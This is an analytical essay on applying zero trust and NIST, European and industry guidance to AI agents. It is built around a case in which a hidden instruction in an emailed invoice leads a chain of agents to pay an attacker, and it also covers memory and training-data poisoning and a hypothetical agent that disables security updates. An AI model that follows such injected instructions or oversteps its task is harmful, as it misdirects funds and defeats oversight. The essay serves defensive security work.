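Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, set out a preliminary draft, numbered IR 8596. They assume that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme. They also decline to define AI, so the draft covers everything from search engines to agents. It has three focus areas:

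- Secure means protecting AI systems, along with the data, suppliers and infrastructure they depend on. The hidden instruction in the invoice belongs here.
- Defend means using AI to improve the organisation's own security. The company could have a model flag payments to unfamiliar accounts, for example.
- Thwart means preparing for attackers who use AI, such as a fraudster who generates a thousand convincing invoices.

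Each subcategory has a proposed priority for each focus area. A 1 means high priority, to address first, and a 2 means moderate priority, to address next. A 3 means "foundational", which covers outcomes that are generally important but less urgent. Megas and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective and expect organisations to adjust them. They gave high ratings to three subcategories that matter for agents:

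| Subcategory | Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-01 | The organisation manages identities and credentials | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PR.AA-05 | The organisation defines, enforces and reviews permissions | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PR.PS-04 | Systems generate logs for continuous monitoring | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under PR.AA-01, Megas and colleagues recommend giving AI systems unique, traceable identities. Each of the three invoice agents would have its own account instead of sharing the clerk's login. If the payments agent misbehaved, the company could see which actions that agent had taken and disable it without stopping the other two.

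For PR.AA-05, the profile advises giving AI systems their own permissions and policies, separate from those of other entities on the network, because AI systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways. Separation of duties is especially useful in the invoice system. If no agent can both add a supplier's bank account and pay it, an attacker has to deceive two agents or an agent and a person.

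The advice on logs is less complete. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues suggest for PR.PS-04 that organizations record settings specific to AI, such as detection thresholds. The advice that logs should show the request, the response and whether the response matched policy appears only under Defend. An investigator would need those records to trace the false account number to the hidden line, so they belong under Secure as well.

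The rating of 3 under Secure for PR.AA-02, which concerns proving identities, looks too low. The draft acknowledges there that an agent may have access to data or tools that its user lacks, which is the condition for a confused deputy. It suggests binding each agent's identity to its credentials with cryptographic signing and mutual authentication. Stronger proof of identity would not have stopped the fraudulent payment, however, because the payments agent was genuine.

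### Criticism of the draft

NIST discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments from the workshop and the consultation. NIST reported that participants wanted more examples involving agents, more use cases and a format they could filter, such as a workbook. They also asked the agency to avoid guidance so specific that it would soon be out of date. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026) lists both the stability of the profile and the demand for specific, risk-based guidance among its main themes.

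These requests are hard to satisfy together. A rule such as "Pay only accounts on the verified supplier list" is easy to test but useless to a hospital that uses AI to read scans. Worked examples are probably the best compromise, since NIST can replace them without changing the outcomes they illustrate.

The priority ratings drew criticism too. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a working session in April describes requests for clearer terms, an extra level and an explanation of how NIST chose the ratings. NIST would prefer to remove the ratings altogether because priorities differ between industries, the ratings might conflict with those in other profiles, and a security manager could struggle to get money for an outcome that NIST had rated lowest. These are good reasons, but without the ratings, a small organisation with one security engineer would have to decide for itself which of 106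 subcategories to tackle first.

Commenters also objected to the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the profile uses where it identifies nothing specific to AI. They considered the phrase ambiguous and thought it could hide risks such as prompt attacks and model theft. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for agents' privileges, checks on data's origin, and tests that a system must pass after recovery. NIST prefers the wording "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which is more modest because it only reports that nothing was found. But NIST's preferred definition of the new phrase still says that the existing programme's activities are sufficient for AI systems, so the assurance that critics disliked would remain.

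NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for its May session on agents and zero trust offers three ways to cover agents: a separate section, additions to every subcategory, or additions to selected ones. For zero trust, the options are to rely on existing publications, write a brief section, or amend selected subcategories. In both cases, NIST prefers to change only selected subcategories, mainly because this keeps the structure readers liked and ties the advice to particular outcomes.

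The essay's list of possible measures is much closer to the invoice problem than the draft itself:

- Govern: set transaction limits, and require extra approval for sensitive operations.
- Identify: keep an inventory of the tools each agent can call.
- Protect: treat all external content as untrusted, apply strict checks before tool calls, and validate high-risk actions a second time.
- Detect: link each action to the request, the tool calls and the approvals behind it.
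- Respond: be able to disable an agent's identity and suspend its tools quickly.
- Recover: confirm that the fix worked before the agent resumes.

A company that did all this would have a good chance of stopping the fraudulent payment if the second validation compared the account number with an independent record. However, these measures were topics for discussion, and the final text may include far fewer of them. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for the same session, includes a mock-up of how PR.AA-01 might look under the preferred option. The mock-up adds a clause to the general advice on tightly limiting access to data, models and tools. Its only change to the Secure column is to include AI agents among the systems whose actions need to be traceable.

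NIST has not yet published the next version, the initial public draft. The project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

### The control overlays

The overlays project grew out of the same consultation. Participants at an earlier profile workshop asked for guidance on implementation, and NIST responded in August 2025 with a concept paper, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. The project covers five use cases:

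1. adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
2. using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which estimates an outcome from data
3. using a single AI agent
4. using several AI agents together
5. developing AI systems

If the company used only the reading agent and had a clerk enter the payments, it would need the single-agent overlay. The full invoice system is a multi-agent case, and its additional risk comes from agents passing data to each other. The orchestrator and the payments agent receive only an account number, so they cannot tell that it came from a hidden line. A useful multi-agent overlay would have to specify what an agent may accept from another and what it must recheck. NIST plans to cover both agent cases in one volume, IR 8605D.

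In October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Earlier documents keep their old titles, so readers may need to search for both names.

The most detailed part so far is an outline for predictive AI. NIST (2026) assumes there that a failure of the AI system would have a moderate impact and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, so the overlay covers only what AI adds. This avoids repetition for a federal agency, but a small company that applied the overlay alone would lack most of the protection that should already be in place. NIST has said it will reconsider the assumption in light of feedback.

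NIST chooses controls by matching them with the attacks and mitigations in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, identifying which controls are already in the baseline, and adapting the selection to a use case. The outline includes two use cases, predicting equipment failures from sensor data and screening job applications. Application screening has the same weakness as the invoice inbox because anyone can submit an application.

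Each entry in the outline has the same fields. The one for AC-6 looks like this in summary:

| Field | Entry for AC-6, least privilege |
|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stage of the AI life cycle | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation's general system for managing access may already cover the AI system |
| Adaptation | Give users, services, models and data pipelines the minimum access they need; least privilege also applies to AI agents; consider separate identities for training, operation and monitoring |
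| Related attacks | Two codes from NIST's taxonomy |

NIST drafted 11 entries as examples. All of them add explanation, and none changes what a control requires. Only the entry for RA-5 also sets a value that the control leaves open, by specifying scans at deployment and after significant changes to a model or its data pipeline. If the agent volume follows this pattern, it will help engineers interpret the catalogue but give auditors few new tests.

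The entry for SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands, would also need rewriting for agents. NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software detects database injection. That may work for a predictive model that reads sensor data, but a language model has no firm division between data and instructions, as David C explained, so this method would miss an instruction hidden in ordinary English.

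NIST intended to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the end of June 2026. As of its 20 October update, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only the concept paper and the January outline, with no overlay for agents. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received over 500 responses to a request for information on agent security, and NIST plans to use them in the agent overlay. The agency aims to finish the whole series in 2027, if it has the resources. Until then, a company with agents has to adapt the general catalogue itself.

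### Existing controls in the invoice system

The table below applies seven controls from SP 800-53 to the invoice system. It is the author's illustration, not NIST's. The last column gives the closest zero trust tenet, numbered as in SP 800-207.

| Control | Connection | What it would check | Zero trust tenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA-9, service identification and authentication | Between the agents and the orchestrator | Each program proves its identity before they communicate | 6: authentication before access |
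| AC-3, access enforcement | Payments agent to bank | The agent has permission to make payments | 6: authorisation before access |
| AC-6, least privilege | Reading agent to mailbox | The agent can read invoices but cannot delete or send mail | 3: least privilege for each session |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Reading agent to orchestrator to payments agent | An account number taken from an email cannot enter a payment order | 4: dynamic policy, in part |
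| SC-7, boundary protection | Company network to bank | Only the payments agent can reach the bank, through one monitored gateway | 1: each service is a resource to protect |
| SI-10, information input validation | Payment order to bank interface | The account number matches the verified supplier list | None directly |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Payments agent to log | A signed record links the payment to the clerk's request and the agents involved | 7: collecting information |

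IA-9, AC-3, AC-6 and SC-7 would all let the fraudulent payment through, as zero trust did. AU-10 would provide evidence afterwards. Only AC-4 and SI-10 could stop it, provided the company wrote suitable rules.

Both controls leave details for the organisation to fill in. AC-4 requires it to enforce the information flow policies it defines, and SI-10 requires it to check the inputs it specifies. The company could meet AC-4 with a rule that keeps personnel records off the internet, and SI-10 by checking that every account number has the right number of digits. The attacker's account would pass both tests. An auditor might find nothing wrong, because the company had implemented each control as it had defined it.

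An agent overlay could be most useful here. It might prohibit data from outside the organisation from determining who receives a payment unless an independent source confirms the recipient. NIST could build on SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, and SR-4, which covers provenance. Both are among the candidate controls for the predictive overlay.

The assumed moderate baseline also leaves gaps. It includes AC-3, AC-4, AC-6, SC-7 and SI-10, but not AU-10, which is only in the high baseline, or IA-9, which is in none. A company could fully implement the moderate baseline without requiring its agents to authenticate to one another under IA-9. NIST should add at least IA-9 to the multi-agent overlay.

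### Training data, model weights and recovery

The catalogue covers several subjects that zero trust largely does not address. Suppose the company fine-tunes the reading agent's model on past invoices, and an attacker has slipped altered examples among them. The model might learn to misread one supplier's account number. The agent's identity and permissions would be unchanged, so an access check would still let it through. Controls on provenance and integrity (SR-4 and SI-7) make the company more likely to find the altered examples before training.

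Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output, need protection from theft and alteration. In the predictive outline, NIST uses control SC-7(10) to prevent attackers from extracting information about a deployed model or its training data, which can help them design further attacks. Zero trust can restrict who queries the model, but it is less useful against an authorised user who reconstructs confidential data from thousands of permitted answers, so NIST also recommends testing for extraction.

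Megas and colleagues also add advice on recovery. Under PR.DS-11, they recommend keeping protected, tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files. After an incident, they advise reducing the model's access, finding the fault in the logs and restoring a stable version. This would work well after the poisoning attack but achieve little after the hidden-instruction attack, because that attack never altered the model and the restored copy would be just as easy to deceive. The company would need to change the payment rule and would still have to ask the bank to recover the money.

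### A model's judgement

NIST based the overlays on the premise, stated in May, that controls for AI will be "largely similar" to those for other software. This is mostly true for the fraudulent payment, because checking an account number against a list is ordinary input validation and works even when the model behaves badly.

The premise is weaker where an agent has to use judgement. Suppose a supplier sends the same bill twice, with a different invoice number and a slightly different description the second time. If the records agent mistakes the second bill for a new charge, the company pays twice, even though the supplier is genuine, the account is on the list, every agent stays within its permissions and the log is accurate. A fixed rule could catch exact duplicates, but the company uses a model partly because real invoices are less tidy.

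SP 800-53 helps indirectly. Under SA-15(1), on quality metrics, NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model that does not meet the standards they have set. The company might require the records agent to classify 99.5 per cent of test invoices correctly. At that rate, the agent would still make about five mistakes in every thousand invoices, and the metric would not show which ones. SI-15 provides for filtering a system's output, but a filter needs a definition of wrong output, and a plausible mistake may pass every check.

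For decisions like these, the company can limit the size of a payment, check a sample of the results or require a person's approval. NIST's suggestions for agents in May included limits and human review, especially for high-risk or irreversible actions. The company would still have to decide which payments fall into those categories.

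## Guides that apply zero trust to AI by name

NIST has not yet published its overlay for agents, but other organisations have written guides that apply zero trust to AI systems. The German and French cybersecurity agencies issued one in August 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, followed in February 2026 with a framework that lets agents earn more freedom over time. Anthropic and Microsoft have also written guidance for companies that deploy agents. All of these guides are voluntary. They all recommend giving agents their own identities and narrow permissions, but they differ on how much an agent's good record should count and on whether access checks are enough.

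### The Franco-German design principles

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* in 2025 for people who design or operate systems built on large language models (LLMs). The paper concentrates on the application around the model and prescribes no particular technology.

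ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page lists the paper under 11 August 2025, but the agency's summary, ANSSI and BSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), is dated 12 May 2026. The summary mentions no new edition, so the later date probably marks a reposting.

The two agencies want to reduce the risk from evasion attacks, data poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion attacks use crafted input to make a model misbehave. BSI counts instructions hidden in emails and websites as evasion attacks, so the doctored invoice is one. Privacy attacks extract confidential information.

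BSI and ANSSI propose six principles. The table pairs each one with a risk and a possible measure in the invoice system. These pairings are illustrations and don't come from the agencies' paper.

| Principle | Risk | Possible measure | Effect on the fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | An agent reaches data it doesn't need | The reading agent has its own account, which opens only the invoice mailbox | None |
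| Input and output restrictions | Hidden instructions get in, or harmful output gets out | The reading agent can return a supplier's name, invoice number and amount, but no account number | Stops it, if the account comes from the verified supplier list |
| Sandboxing | A deceived agent damages other systems | The reading agent opens attachments in an isolated environment | None, because the false number leaves through the permitted channel |
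| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | Misuse goes unnoticed | The system holds any payment to a new account until a clerk confirms it | Stops it, if the clerk checks the number |
| Threat intelligence | A known trick works again | Security staff add newly reported ways of hiding text to their tests | Makes it less likely |
| Awareness | Staff trust the output too readily | Clerks learn to telephone a supplier whose account has changed | May stop it |

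SP 800-207 also covers several of these principles, including authentication, monitoring and threat intelligence. Restrictions on input and output go further, because they limit what a permitted program may send.

A fixed output format restricts the data more effectively than a filter for suspicious phrases. If the reading agent's report has no field for an account number, even an attacker who completely controls the agent has nowhere to put one. The attacker could still report a different supplier or amount, but the records agent could compare that with a purchase order.

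In its summary, ANSSI highlights three recommendations: limiting the system's access rights, making its decision-making transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. Transparency is probably the hardest for the invoice company, because a log can show that the account number came from the reading agent, but not why the model used the hidden line instead of the supplier's printed details.

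BSI and ANSSI present the principles as a way to mitigate attacks. In a separate guide to evasion attacks, BSI recommended technical filters, careful prompt design and organisational safeguards, but said there was "no single bullet proof solution", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. On 30 October 2026, ANSSI also published *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, a short guide for security professionals on securing agentic systems.

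### The Agentic Trust Framework

The Franco-German paper explains how designers can contain a system but gives less guidance on when a company should let an agent act alone. That is the main subject of the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026). Its author, Josh Woodruff, is a research fellow of the Alliance and runs MassiveScale.AI, which offers help implementing the framework. The text is free to use and adapt.

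The Alliance announced on 29 April that it had acquired the framework's specification, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), released for peer review in June, builds the framework into a wider model for governing agents.

The starting rule is that no agent deserves trust by default, whatever its purpose or claimed abilities. Five elements put the rule into practice:

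- Identity: each agent has a unique identifier tied to cryptographic credentials, a documented owner, a declared purpose and a machine-readable list of its capabilities.
- Behaviour: the system logs every action, learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it.
- Data governance: the system validates inputs, looks for prompt injection, masks personal data, checks outputs and tracks where data came from.
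- Segmentation: the company lists the resources and actions open to the agent, and caps the rate of operations, the size of each transaction and the cumulative damage.
- Incident response: the agent halts after repeated failures, a person can shut it down in under a second, and the company can undo its actions where possible.

Of the framework's elements, data governance comes closest to addressing the invoice problem. A system that tracked the account number's origin could refuse to pay an account that appeared only in an email. But the framework's build plan is weaker than its list of elements. The plan has three stages, the last of which supports fully autonomous agents, but none of them recommends tools for injection detection or origin tracking. They rely on data format checks, personal data detection and output filters. The attacker's account number would pass because it has the right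 format.

The most distinctive part is a ladder of four levels, named after jobs:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Possible role in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read, analyse and report | Oversee it continuously | Lists the invoices due this month |
| Junior | Propose actions and carry out those a person approves | Approve every action | Prepares payment orders for the clerk |
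| Senior | Carry out agreed types of action within limits | Receive notice afterwards | Pays invoices up to $5,000 and tells the clerk |
| Principal | Work independently within its domain | Set strategy and handle unusual cases | Runs the monthly batch and refers only the odd cases |

To move up, an agent must pass all five of what the Cloud Security Alliance calls gates:

| Gate | To Junior | To Senior | To Principal |
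|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Two weeks as an Intern; available more than 99% of the time | Four weeks as a Junior; accuracy above 95%; availability above 99.5% | Eight weeks as a Senior; accuracy above 99%; availability above 99.9% |
| Security | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Also a penetration test | Also adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success measures, a baseline and stakeholders' agreement | Also a calculation of the return on investment | As for Senior |
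| Incidents | No critical incidents | Also an analysis of causes and proof that the fixes worked | As for Senior |
| Approval | Technical and business owners | Also the security team | Also the risk committee |

An agent that passed every gate on the first attempt could rise from Intern to Principal in 14 weeks. Any significant incident after that triggers automatic demotion.

The gates give a finance director grounds to resist colleagues who want to automate faster, but the security tests are in the wrong order. A Senior agent already acts without approval, yet the framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal. Penetration testers might try prompt injection earlier, but the list doesn't require it. A payments agent should be tested with doctored invoices before it is allowed to make payments without approval.

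The accuracy score for a Junior agent has a different weakness, because it depends on how often people accept the agent's recommendations. A clerk who approves everything unread gives the agent a perfect score. The Alliance names approval fatigue as a main risk at this level, but fatigue would help an agent qualify for promotion. The company could correct for this by adding a few false payment orders to the queue and counting how many the clerk rejects.

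The Alliance supports the model with one case, about an unnamed healthcare IT team that had narrowly avoided an incident with an over-privileged automated workflow. The team kept its new agent read-only for two weeks, then let it propose fixes for another four weeks. People approved over 95 per cent of the proposals without changes. The account is encouraging about cautious deployment, but it ends while people are still approving every action, so it offers no evidence about agents that act without approval.

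Ranking agents one at a time also misses risks that come from combining them. The reading agent only reads and reports, so it would count as an Intern, the lowest-risk level. An Intern can supposedly do no more damage than disclosing information, wasting resources and producing incorrect analysis. In the invoice system, incorrect analysis sends the money to the attacker. The payments agent would have an excellent record because it always pays whatever account it is given. The company should assign a level to the whole path from the mailbox to the bank.

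The Alliance describes its table matching its requirements to other standards as illustrative, and auditors should treat it with care. The table's references to ISO/IEC 27001 use the numbering of the 2013 edition, which ISO replaced in 2022. For incident response, it cites Article 62 of the EU AI Act, the number used in the draft, but the final Act covers serious incidents in Article 73. It also matches authentication with an outcome in NIST's AI RMF that instead concerns a system's purpose and context.

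### Anthropic's and Microsoft's advice

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models that many companies use to run agents, introduced its guide in *Zero Trust for AI agents* (27 May 2026). The company argues that AI has cut the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation from months to hours, and that agents add further risk because they choose their own tools and steps. The guide's eight-phase plan covers identity, access, sandboxing, input and output controls, and protection of an agent's memory.

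The advice on memory addresses an attack that access checks would not catch. Suppose the hidden line tells the reading agent to remember that a supplier has changed banks. If the agent keeps notes between runs, it could report the false account again next month, even when the supplier's new invoice is clean. The access check would pass because the agent is only reading its own notes.

Anthropic sorts its controls into three tiers, Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, according to an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk. Pomerium, which sells access controls, describes the tiers in *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) as ranging from basic controls to those for the highest-stakes environments. On that reading, the invoice company would put strong controls around the payments agent from the first day because of the damage the agent could do. Under the Alliance's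 framework, the company would use the agent's record to decide when people can step back. Starting from the possible damage is safer, because the company knows the size of its monthly batch before it knows how reliable the agent is.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticizes the guide for having neither named authors nor sources and calls it "a commercial". According to ForkLog, the guide does refer to SP 800-207 and to implementation guidelines from the US National Security Agency, and Anthropic presents it as practical help, not as a universal compliance scheme. The critic still has a point, because those references show where the principles come from but not how well the controls work on agents.

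Microsoft's *Minute de l'expert Mars*, an information sheet in French, recommends treating an agent as a first-class account in Entra ID, the company's identity management service. The agent signs in with certificates and short-lived tokens instead of a password. It receives minimal, temporary permissions, and the system logs its connections, calls to other software and access to data.

Microsoft also gives each agent an owner, a sponsor and a manager, which would help the invoice company ensure that someone is responsible for every agent. The company could find out which agent paid the wrong account and disable it, but the model's reasons would be as obscure as before. The sheet's claim that this approach turns the agent from a black box into an identified, traceable and revocable actor is therefore only partly right.

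Both companies sell AI agents, along with security products that fit their advice. Anthropic's announcement ends with an invitation to try Claude Security, and Microsoft's sheet is written for customers who use Entra ID. This doesn't make the measures wrong, and a company could carry out most of them with other products. But customers should not expect either seller to dwell on the cheapest safeguard, which may be to have an employee make a particular decision instead of an AI agent.

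### Whether a good record can justify trust

Zero trust allows the policy engine to consider an agent's history, and Rose and colleagues prefer that it does. Suppose the invoice company scores each payment, and an agent's clean record raises the threshold for a clerk's approval from $1,000 to $2,000. The engine still makes a fresh decision on every payment, considering the record along with the account, the amount and the state of the software.

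After an agent is promoted to Senior, the person who used to approve each payment is told about it only after the bank has paid. The agent's track record replaces that prior approval. As far as human approval is concerned, a promoted agent is in the kind of implicit trust zone that Rose and colleagues want to shrink.

Access checks continue at every level. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* calls for identity to be "verified at every interaction", and the framework limits senior agents' transactions too. The Alliance therefore applies zero trust to access but grants standing trust to the judgement behind each request. Whether a company should accept this depends on what the record measures.

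A record is good evidence about everyday mistakes. If the invoice system makes a thousand payments in six months, it makes about 300 in the eight weeks that an agent must spend as a Senior. If it makes no mistakes in those weeks, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit for its true error rate, with 95 per cent confidence, at three divided by the number of payments, which is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. The rule assumes that the payments are independent and that future invoices will resemble past ones.

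Attackers break the second assumption, and attacks are rare enough for a vulnerable agent to look safe. The risk register used assumed figures of ten doctored invoices a year and a 5 per cent chance of success for each. The company would expect about 1.5 of them in eight weeks, and the chance that none succeeds is 0.95 to the power of 1.5, or roughly 93 per cent. The agent would probably be promoted with the weakness intact. Even a successful fraud might not be discovered before the promotion decision, because a supplier can take weeks to report a missing payment.

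An afternoon of testing would reveal much more about this risk than two months without an incident. If the company's own testers send the same agent a hundred doctored invoices, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. However, an attacker may be more inventive than the testers.

An agent's record also applies to only one version of the system. If the supplier replaces the model, the agent may behave differently while keeping its name, credentials and rank, and the company's eight weeks of evidence would be about the old version.

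The best defence of earned autonomy is that the usual alternatives are worse. Many companies would otherwise give an agent full freedom at once, or make people approve so many actions that they stop reading them. Starting with read-only access delays harm and gives staff time to notice problems, and government agencies have advised companies to extend autonomy gradually. Earned autonomy is compatible with zero trust if an agent loses its added autonomy when its model or tools change, and if gaining autonomy never disables a fixed rule such as the verified supplier list.

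*Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, criticises applications in which one model can call any function in any context, because anyone who gets text into the model may gain all of its powers. It recommends limiting a model's capabilities at each moment according to the data it has been exposed to. A payments agent would lose the ability to choose an account as soon as it received text from an outside email, however long it had been in use. This is a better basis for deciding what an agent may do than promoting it, and is closer to zero trust, because the decision depends on the present request.

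Attribit ID, which promotes its own approach, raises a similar objection. It calls the Alliance's framework the most operationally complete specification currently available from an outside body, but argues that a company should restrict what an agent can do before anyone verifies the agent. The supplier list is one such restriction, and it would stop the fraudulent payment whether the payments agent was new or had run for a year without error.

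### Whether zero trust is enough for agents

People who consider zero trust sufficient see an agent as another non-human user, like the services and scripts that companies have managed for years. TechRadar's opinion article *Zero Trust* argues that AI makes zero trust more necessary, and that only identity-based authorisation and enforcement can secure complex interactions between users, agents, models and databases.

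In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that principles that have guided security engineers for five decades should also guide the design of agents. Besides least privilege, these include defence in depth (several layers of protection), complete mediation (a check on every access to every resource) and psychological acceptability (controls that people find easy enough to use properly). They combine the principles in AgentSandbox, a conceptual framework that applies safeguards throughout an agent's life cycle.

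The great advantage of this view is that the enforcement point doesn't have to understand the agent. It can refuse a payment to an unlisted account whether the model was tricked, misread a scan or produced the request for some reason nobody can reconstruct. Companies also have the staff and tools for this work. On this view, the fraudulent payment got through because the company had left out a rule. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection Resilient LLMs* recommends applying zero trust to these systems, starting with whatever most needs protection. It recommends controlling prompt injection partly through microsegmentation, which divides a system into small zones with their own access rules. In the invoice system, the bank interface most needs protection, so the company could put the missing check on account numbers there.

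The opposing view is that permissions limit what an agent can access but not how it uses that access. Anthropic concedes that traditional access controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". A payments agent, for example, must be able to make payments, so no permission setting can both keep it useful and rule out a bad payment.

In IT Finanzmagazin's *Versteckte Anweisung in der Kundenmail* (2026), Thomas Boele of the security company Check Point says he thinks zero trust's principles remain the same, but that checking only at connection time is not enough for software that chooses its next tool at every step. For each action, he wants the system to check who gave the agent its task, whether the request fits that task and whether the agent needs the data. Identity tokens can help with the first check, but the other two require some understanding of the task.

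*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains why that understanding is hard to turn into rules. With conventional software, a developer decides in advance what a program does, so others can work out which permissions it needs. With an agent, "there is no app developer and there is no app". The user builds up the task one step at a time, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last, so nobody can list the permissions beforehand.

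A company could have a language model write the list as the task develops. The paper objects that the trusted computing base, the part of a system on which all its security depends, would then become probabilistic. Engineers can in principle prove that a conventional policy checker follows a precise specification, but a model that predicts policies has no such specification. An attacker who can mislead the agent might also mislead the model that decides what the agent may do. This is the best argument against relying on zero trust alone, because least privilege offers little protection when nobody can reliably say what the task requires.

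*Agentic Zero Trust* (DrZeroTrust Research Division, 2026) calls for a third layer beside identity and authorisation, which continuously compares an agent's apparent intent with its declared role. This might expose a reading agent that began searching personnel files. It would probably miss the fraudulent payment, because the payments agent does exactly what its role describes.

The survey evidence gives the critics limited support. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* cites a 2026 report in which more than two-thirds of organisations suspected that AI agents had accessed data beyond their intended scope. The industry group concludes that security teams need more than authentication and access control. But an agent that can open data outside its scope has overly broad permissions, which least privilege is meant to prevent. The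 figure also reflects suspicions rather than confirmed cases. Experiments in which attackers work through an authorised agent are a better test of the critics' claim.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "zero trust". Products that verify identities and grant access are insufficient on their own, since every such check passed in the invoice case. If zero trust instead means accepting nothing without verification, including data from a colleague's agent, it also covers the missing rule. SP 800-207 falls between these meanings because its principles are broad enough to justify checking the account number, but its tenets and components deal with access.

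How much the broader meaning helps depends on the task. Paying invoices is repetitive, and the company can list the acceptable accounts in advance, so conventional software can enforce the important rule, which is to pay only those accounts. An assistant that a manager asks to "sort out the problem with this supplier" might reasonably send an email, withhold a payment or cancel an order. A company can cap the cost of each action and require approval for the irreversible ones, but it cannot list the right actions beforehand. For that assistant, the critics are right that no access rule can address some of the risk.

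## Cybersecurity agencies' guidance on AI agents and the incidents they cause

Government cybersecurity agencies issued two sets of voluntary guidance on agents in 2026. In May, six agencies from five countries advised organisations on how to adopt agents and which work not to give them. In October, three US agencies advised AI developers on what to do when an agent oversteps its limits. Between those dates, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, and OpenAI took twelve weeks to notify the agency responsible for the portal.

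### Five kinds of risk

ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the joint work of the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing cybersecurity programmes, because agents run on ordinary software and networks and face many of the same attacks. They sort the risks into five categories:

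- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. One example is a calendar assistant that can open everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person who asked.
- Design and configuration risks come from choices made before the agent starts work, such as checking its permissions once at start-up and relying on the answer from then on.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates, because updates require restarts.
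- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside data, through which one component's error becomes another's input.
- Accountability risks concern the difficulty of establishing afterwards which agent or which decision caused an outcome.

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with the example of a procurement agent. An organisation lets it approve purchases and correspond with vendors, and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays. Nobody reviews these permissions after deployment, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then gains the agent's privileges by compromising a minor tool in its workflow. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted identity.

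The agencies call this a confused deputy, and Hardy would have too. But the procurement agent had far more access than its work required, so least privilege would have removed much of the danger. The payments agent in the invoice system had only the access it needed and still paid a criminal. The procurement scenario therefore makes zero trust look more effective than the invoice case does.

The agencies' scenario for structural risks begins with a small flaw in how planning, retrieval and execution agents hand off work. The agents keep replanning and passing on vague subtasks until they strain the system's resources. Some components fail, and other agents start producing false output, which the next agents accept as true. One of them picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises a second agent. False information then spreads,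 and sensitive documents become accessible.

This story is invented and involves a good deal of bad luck, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. But agents routinely accept each other's output as true, as the orchestrator did with the attacker's account number.

### Measures drawn from zero trust

ASD's ACSC and its partners refer organisations to SP 800-207 and adapt several zero trust measures to agents. The last column of the table applies each measure to the procurement scenario, which the agencies don't do.

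| Measure | How it works | Effect in the procurement scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Central policy decision point | It checks identity and permission for each request while the agent is running | Access granted at deployment no longer lasts indefinitely |
| Fresh proof of identity | The agent proves its identity cryptographically before every privileged call | A copied session is not enough to approve a payment |
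| Registry of agents | The system refuses any agent or key that is not on the list, and staff regularly compare the list with the agents actually running | The attacker cannot add an agent of their own |
| Segmentation | High-risk agents run in separate zones and cannot write to the logs | The attacker has more trouble reaching other agents and cannot erase the evidence |
| Short-lived credentials | They expire when the job is complete | Stolen credentials soon stop working |

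A second scenario shows why the agencies want permissions checked on each request. An organisation connects a customer support agent to another company's scheduling software without reviewing the software's privileges. When an attacker compromises the software, the agent keeps using stored permission decisions and calls account functions that should have required a new check. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions again on each call would give the system a chance to refuse those calls.

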